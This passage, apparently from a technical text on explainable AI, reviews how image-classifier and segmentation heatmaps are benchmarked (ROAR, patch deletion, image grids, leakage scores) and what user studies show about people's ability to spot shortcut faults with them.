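ROAR ("remove and retrain") addresses the problem that images with pixels removed are unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018, use a heatmap method to rank the pixels of every training and test image. They replace the highest-ranked pixels, a fixed share of each image, with an average colour, then train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. If the heatmap method has found the important pixels, accuracy should fall more than it does after random removal. Because the new network is trained on images with gaps, the gaps alone should no longer cause errors.

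Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking on ROAR. This is limited evidence against them, because ROAR measures how much information remains for a new network to learn from. Suppose the original network steered by the left lane marking and ignored the right one. A faithful method highlights the left marking, and ROAR removes it from every image. The new network learns to steer by the right marking and is just as accurate, so the faithful method fails the test.

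The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map marks a pedestrian exactly, removing those pixels leaves a grey hole in the shape of a pedestrian, which a new network can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high, so the test again penalises a map that found the right pixels. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* calls this information leakage. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Testing ten methods with five different shares of removed pixels requires 50 new networks, and repeating the training to check for chance differences requires more.

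*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* proposes deleting one patch at a time from a fixed grid. For each patch, the researcher adds up the heatmap's values and records how much the class's logit falls when the patch is missing. The score is the rank correlation between these two lists. If d_m is the difference between the two ranks of patch m, and P is the number of patches, then with no ties

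ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_m d_m² / (P × (P² − 1))

Suppose a heatmap gives four patches totals of 8, 5, 2 and 1, and removing each one lowers the logit by 3, 4, 1 and 0 respectively. The two rankings differ only in the order of the top two patches, so Σ d_m² is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

An image with one missing patch is much closer to a normal photograph than one with half its pixels gone, and such images are easy to include in training. The grid is fixed because patches that followed the outlines of objects could leak information. The score also allows a fairer comparison between networks, because it depends only on how the patches rank by the fall in the logit. If a fragile network's logit fell twice as far for every patch, its score would not change. But deleting one patch at a time misses redundant evidence, as Kim and Canny's masking did. If either of two lane markings is enough to produce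 the output, a map that correctly highlights both loses points.

### Image grids with one possible source of evidence

In all of these tests, researchers infer from the output which pixels the network used. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele instead designed a test in which they knew in advance which pixels the network could not have used.

They join photographs of different classes into a grid, such as a car, a dog, a stop sign and a bicycle in a 2 × 2 square. In the strictest version, they also change the network so that each class's logit receives information from only one cell. The logit for "car" then depends on the car's cell alone, and any brightness elsewhere in its heatmap is certainly wrong. The score is the share of the map's positive values that falls in the right cell:

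L = Σ_(i,j)∈cell H⁺(i, j) / Σ_(i,j) H⁺(i, j)

where H⁺ is the heatmap with negative values set to zero. If the four cells contain totals of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the car's cell has the 6, the score is 0.6. A map of uniform brightness gets 0.25.

Grad-CAM can fail this test because a channel that helps to recognise the car may also respond to the bicycle, and the heatmap then highlights both. Seg-Grad-CAM can be bright outside a pixel's receptive field for the same reason. The plain gradient doesn't have this problem, because it is exactly zero at every pixel that cannot affect the logit.

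In an easier version, Rao and colleagues leave the network intact and assume that the evidence for "car" lies in the photograph of the car. This is usually reasonable, but if a network recognised cars partly by asphalt, and the bicycle stood on a road, a faithful map could be bright in the bicycle's cell.

Tests on image grids only detect errors between cells, not within them. A method that highlighted the whole correct cell evenly would get a perfect score without showing whether the network used the wheels, the windows or the road beneath the car. The strict version also tests the method on an altered network, so the results are evidence about the method in general, and a good score does not guarantee that its map of a particular street scene is correct.

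### A segmentation benchmark from 2026

Most of these tests were designed for classifiers, which give each image one score per class. In March 2026, Sakib and colleagues published a benchmark for segmentation. It uses two collections of everyday photographs, Pascal VOC and SBD (the Semantic Boundaries Dataset), and three pretrained networks, FCN, DeepLabV3 and LRASPP. It compares four kinds of heatmap: pooled gradients (as in Seg-Grad-CAM), elementwise gradients, masking one region at a time, and the researchers' own combination of the last two.

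Sakib and colleagues separate removal inside the target region from removal outside it. Let S be the target score for the intact photograph, S_in the score after removing highlighted pixels inside the region, and S_out the score after removing highlighted pixels outside it. Then

target drop = (S − S_in) / S

off-target drop = |S − S_out| / S

leakage = off-target drop / target drop

Suppose the score for a car is 0.90. Removing pixels inside the car lowers it to 0.45, and removing pixels outside lowers it to 0.81. As fractions of the original score, the target drop is 0.5 and the off-target drop is 0.1. The leakage is the off-target drop divided by the target drop, or 0.2. The benchmark treats a high target drop and low leakage as good. It also measures insertion, how stable each map is when the image changes slightly, and how long the map takes to compute.

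No method was best on every measure. Masking had the highest target drop, followed by the combination, which did better than both kinds of gradient map. Elementwise gradients gave the most stable maps and were the fastest, whereas masking on a 14 × 14 grid needs 196 extra runs of the network for each map. Pooled gradients did best on insertion. The table shows the average insertion gain and its standard deviation between runs.

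| Dataset | Pooled gradients | Elementwise gradients | Masking | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBD (11 runs) | 0.281 ± 0.196 | 0.226 ± 0.199 | 0.097 ± 0.037 | 0.114 ± 0.047 |
| Pascal VOC (6 runs) | 0.123 ± 0.094 | 0.060 ± 0.009 | 0.031 ± 0.013 | 0.074 ± 0.017 |

Masking ranked first on deletion and last on insertion in both datasets. Sakib and colleagues attribute the high insertion scores of pooled gradients to their broader maps, which score well on insertion even when they are less selective. Someone who looked only at insertion would choose pooled gradients, even though their maps can be bright in places that have no influence on the target region.

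The averages can also hide large differences between networks. On Pascal VOC, elementwise gradients had an average off-target drop of 0.982, but the figures for individual networks were about 0.116 for LRASPP, 0.265 for FCN and 2.565 for DeepLabV3. A score that cannot go below zero cannot fall by more than 100%, so DeepLabV3's figure must come largely from images whose score rose after the removal, probably from a very low starting point. The same thing happened in both of DeepLabV3's runs, so it wasn't due to one random seed.

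### How far the benchmark's results carry

Masking does best on the deletion test partly because the method and the test measure similar things. A masking map ranks regions by how much hiding them lowers the score, and the target drop measures how much removing the highest-ranked regions lowers the score. Masking is the most direct method for a researcher who wants to know the effect of hiding regions. But this result is weak evidence that masking would also do best on a test that works differently, such as one that uses image grids or natural-looking replacements for the hidden regions.

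Low leakage isn't always good either. Hoyer and colleagues found that bicycles were the most important context for riders on Cityscapes. If a network needs the bicycle to label a rider, a faithful map highlights the bicycle, and removing it lowers the rider's score. The benchmark counts this as leakage, even though the map correctly shows something the network used. The same would happen with the network that recognises pedestrians by the pavement. Leakage therefore partly measures how plausible a map is, although its formula uses the network's output.

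Sakib and colleagues report no significance tests, and some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On SBD, pooled gradients beat elementwise gradients on insertion by 0.055, but both have standard deviations of nearly 0.2. Much of this variation may come from differences between the networks, which affect both methods alike. Comparing the two methods within each run would show whether the advantage is consistent.

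The benchmark also contains no road scenes. Its photographs generally show a few fairly large objects, whereas a Cityscapes frame can contain dozens of cars, poles and pedestrians, many of them tiny. The failures Sakib and colleagues show suggest that this difference would matter. Their combined maps covered too little of thin structures, which on a street include poles and railings. The maps also sometimes highlighted textured areas that often appear beside an object, and a street has many textured surfaces next to the objects a car has to recognise.

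A researcher could adapt these tests to the dark patch that the network mislabelled as car, without waiting for a road-scene benchmark. The target score would be the car logit minus the road logit over the patch. The researcher would remove the brightest 5% of the heatmap outside the patch, then repeat the test on areas of the same size and shape elsewhere in the frame. If the first removal lowered the score by 4 and twenty control removals lowered it by 0 to 0.5, the highlighted area would clearly matter to this mistake. If the controls lowered it by 3 to 5, the network would be reacting to gaps in the image rather than to the loss of the highlighted area in particular.

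## Whether heatmaps reveal faults to the people who read them

Engineers and researchers increasingly use heatmaps to look for faults, assuming that anyone who looks at them will notice when a network has learned the wrong thing. If a network recognises pedestrians by the pavement beneath them, an engineer will find the fault only if the heatmap is bright on the pavement, the engineer notices this, and the engineer concludes that the network may miss a pedestrian in the middle of the road. The engineer might instead suppose that the network was responding to the pedestrian's shoes, or that a little context does no harm. If each of the three steps succeeded four times out of five, the engineer would find the fault only about half the time.

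### The source tag on horse photographs

In the best-known success, heatmaps exposed a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but has no real connection with it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises hand-designed descriptions of small image patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older design.

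The team used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to draw heatmaps for both classifiers. The network's heatmap was bright on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest on a tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed for years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the photographs, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" but hardly affected the network. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse", which confirmed that it relied on the tag, as the heatmap had suggested.

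The tag was easy to recognise as a fault because it was compact, lay away from the animal and clearly had nothing to do with horses. The team could also compare the map with that of a second classifier. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) claims that, in the extreme case, a single test image is enough to detect such a fault, but that image has to contain the tag. An engineer who picks five horse photographs at random has a 67% chance of including a tagged one. If only 1% of photographs contained the shortcut, picking 100 would give a 63% chance. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds that heatmaps may not reveal a shortcut in every image, even when the network consistently uses it.

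The convolutional network had a shortcut of its own, which the team missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network needed square inputs, so the software padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise them. The team discovered this only after a program had sorted the heatmaps into groups. They then found that changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Several of them had helped to invent LRP, so inexperience does not explain why they overlooked the padding.

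### Networks with planted faults

Published successes cannot show how often heatmaps fail to reveal faults, because faults that everyone missed go unreported. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting faults in advance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault and examined up to 15 heatmap methods in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*.

| Fault | How the team planted it | Result |
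|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Every bird appeared against sky and every dog against bamboo | Maps highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | They swapped the labels of 10% of the training images | Maps for mislabelled images looked much the same as with correct labels |
| Lost weights | They replaced learned weights with random ones, from the top layer down | Maps from guided backpropagation and similar methods hardly changed |
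| Unfamiliar images | They gave networks images unlike their training data | Some maps looked like those of a network trained on such images |

The network trained on misleading backgrounds could tell sky from bamboo in 97% of pictures with no animal, so it had learned the shortcut. The team compared its heatmaps with heatmaps of the same backgrounds without the animal, and the structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.78 and 0.98. They then made a stricter comparison, with a mask that covered exactly the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

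Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw dog photographs, the network's labels and heatmaps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), so the results are median ratings rather than detection rates.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
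|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers rejected the network with wrong training labels most firmly, but mainly because of its predictions. The same was true of lost weights and unfamiliar images. Someone who sees a network label a beagle as a pug can reject it without a heatmap. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) used a software agent instead of human testers and found a similar pattern with planted wrong labels. The agent was right more than 95% of the time when given the network's predictions, but only 50–65% of the time when given heatmaps.

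The misleading background is a better test of heatmaps, because a network can use such a shortcut and still give the right labels. Most testers reported that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the network. These testers had trouble drawing the right conclusion from what they saw. The low median ratings for two of the methods suggest that the maps may have helped somewhat, but the study had no comparison group without heatmaps.

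### Shortcuts that the reader does not suspect

Looking for a known shortcut is much easier than discovering an unknown one. For example, when Hoyer and colleagues planted background textures to test grid saliency, they knew which half of the heatmap should be bright. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied both situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

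They planted a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and measured

spurious score = images that switched to the planted class / images tested

If adding the tag switched 90 of 100 images, the score would be 0.9. A network counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

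The table gives the range of average SSIM for hand X-rays across four methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

| Maps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map and a mask of the shortcut | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and normal networks' maps, for images with the shortcut | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Faulty and normal networks' maps, for images without the shortcut | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |

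A high value is good only in the top row. The maps highlighted the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur, even though the researchers knew where to look. The middle row measures false alarms. Maps of the normal network often resembled those of the faulty one, so an engineer could easily blame the tag in a network that ignored it. Guided backpropagation matched the tag best but also gave the most false alarms, probably because it tends to trace edges and a printed tag has many edges.

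The bottom row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only images without it. Three of the methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the two networks' maps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the maps would not reveal the fault. An engineer who has one doubtful network and no clean copy to compare it with can make little use of the difference. Two clean networks that started from different random weights might also produce different maps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, and argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, though an engineer would still need some way to recognise the difference in practice.

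Adebayo and colleagues then tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned a random subset about possible shortcuts and asked everyone to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. A control group saw only predictions. Others saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or TCAV results. TCAV measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept, such as a tag, that the user defines with example images. The table gives the median ratings.

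| Participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who saw heatmaps rated the faulty network one point lower than those who saw only predictions, so the maps may have made them more cautious. But they did not reject the network, even after a warning. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it, and TCAV can expose a shortcut only if someone thinks to test for it.

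Many faults in street scenes are probably more like the blurred background than the tag. A tag on an X-ray is clearly not part of the bones, but pavement is normally found under a pedestrian, so an engineer who sees it highlighted may find nothing odd. NVIDIA's engineers, for instance, noticed that PilotNet relied on simulator distortions from how it drove, not from a heatmap.

### Predicting the network's answers

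Understanding a network should also help people predict what it will do and recognise its mistakes. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested this for four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM, in 19 online studies with 50 participants each. Participants who saw a prediction with its Grad-CAM map believed 72% of the correct predictions of bird species and 67% of the wrong ones. For ImageNet photographs, the figures were 71% and 55%.

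In the main test, participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same photograph, each for a different class. They had to choose the map for the correct class without seeing the class names. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Question | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which class is correct? | 71% | 26% | 51% | 30% |
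| Which class did the network choose? | 69% | 54% | 48% | 36% |

The low scores for wrong predictions could occur even if the maps were faithful. If a network mistakes a crow for a raven, a faithful map for "raven" shows what supported the mistake and may look convincing. The lower row is a fairer test of whether people can read the map. Participants did better than chance but still misjudged nearly half of the network's wrong choices for birds and almost two-thirds for ImageNet.

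*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which gives unreliable answers. This criticism mainly concerns explanations that compare parts of an image with training examples, and applies less to the Grad-CAM test, where people choose one of four maps.

Kim and colleagues also asked how much more accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before people preferred it to one with explanations. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses, such as interpreting scenes for a self-driving car. They were therefore willing to give up more accuracy for explanations where mistakes are more dangerous, even though the explanations had given them limited help. The question was hypothetical,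 and the participants were crowd workers, not engineers who build self-driving cars.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found similar results for LRP maps in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. The maps helped people learn about some features that a network was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images. People can evidently learn what a network responds to without learning how it weighs one feature against another. Synthesised images also give little help in predicting a channel's more moderate responses.

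*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment with better-qualified readers. The researchers recruited graduates in information and communication technology and analysed responses from 166 of them. Each participant saw maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with their maps, estimated how often a ResNet-50 classified images of that class correctly, and judged which of six further photographs it would get right.

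Participants did best with Grad-CAM, but only slightly. Their estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with guided backpropagation and 21 with LIME. They misjudged 37%, 39% and 40% of the further photographs, respectively. Every group saw maps, so the study can't show whether any of the maps helped. Someone who answered "correct" every time would have made fewer errors than the Grad-CAM group if the network was right on more than 63% of the photographs.

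Participants were equally satisfied with all three methods, at about 4 out of 5, so their satisfaction was a poor guide to which maps helped them most. Automatic scores were also a poor guide, since guided backpropagation came first on four of the seven measures.

In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) argue that heatmaps contain too little information about a network's accuracy, the relationships between its classes, and the effects of modifying an image. If so, even a very careful reader could not predict these things from a heatmap. They also argue that existing evaluations do not compare heatmap methods fairly, which would make it hard for engineers to choose a better one.

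### Helping readers find faults

One reply to these results is that a heatmap only has to suggest a fault worth testing. Lapuschkin and colleagues used their map of the horse photograph this way, and relied on cutting and pasting the tag for proof. A false alarm then wastes the time of an extra experiment instead of leading to a wrong conclusion. To make the experiment informative, Adebayo and colleagues advise drawing heatmaps for images that contain the suspected shortcut, and for the class it favours. An engineer who suspects the pavement should therefore look at maps for "person" in scenes with pavement, then run the test with pasted pedestrians. But this method misses faults that no heatmap has led anyone to suspect.

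Summarising many heatmaps can bring more of these faults to light. The program that exposed the aeroplane padding, called SpRAy, works as follows:

1. Draw an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Use spectral clustering, which groups items by their similarity, to sort the heatmaps.
3. Inspect the groups for evidence that seems out of place.

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other equipment in another, and on the source tag in the remaining two, one of upright photographs and the other of wide ones. An engineer could inspect examples from four groups instead of hundreds of maps. A person still has to decide whether each group reflects a fault, which is less obvious for hurdles than for a tag. The method may be less effective for street scenes, because a tag or a border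 stays in much the same place, while the pavement under a pedestrian appears in different parts of the frame. Cropping every heatmap around the pedestrian before sorting might help.

Training readers is a third possibility, but the evidence for it is weak. Kares and colleagues gave their participants written instructions, comprehension questions and two worked examples. About 96% then agreed that they understood how to evaluate a classifier with the maps, but even the best group misjudged more than a third of the photographs. A general warning about shortcuts did not change the median rating that SmoothGrad users gave the faulty network.

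More specific instructions may be more effective. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that readers may misinterpret a map if they don't know which question it answers. Fur texture might explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" without explaining why it chose "dog" over "cat". Labelling a heatmap of the dark patch "why car and not road?" would remove this ambiguity. Engineers could also practise on a mixture of clean networks and networks with planted faults, then be told which were which. They would learn how many faults they had missed and how many false alarms they had raised, which the participants could not tell from their own confidence.
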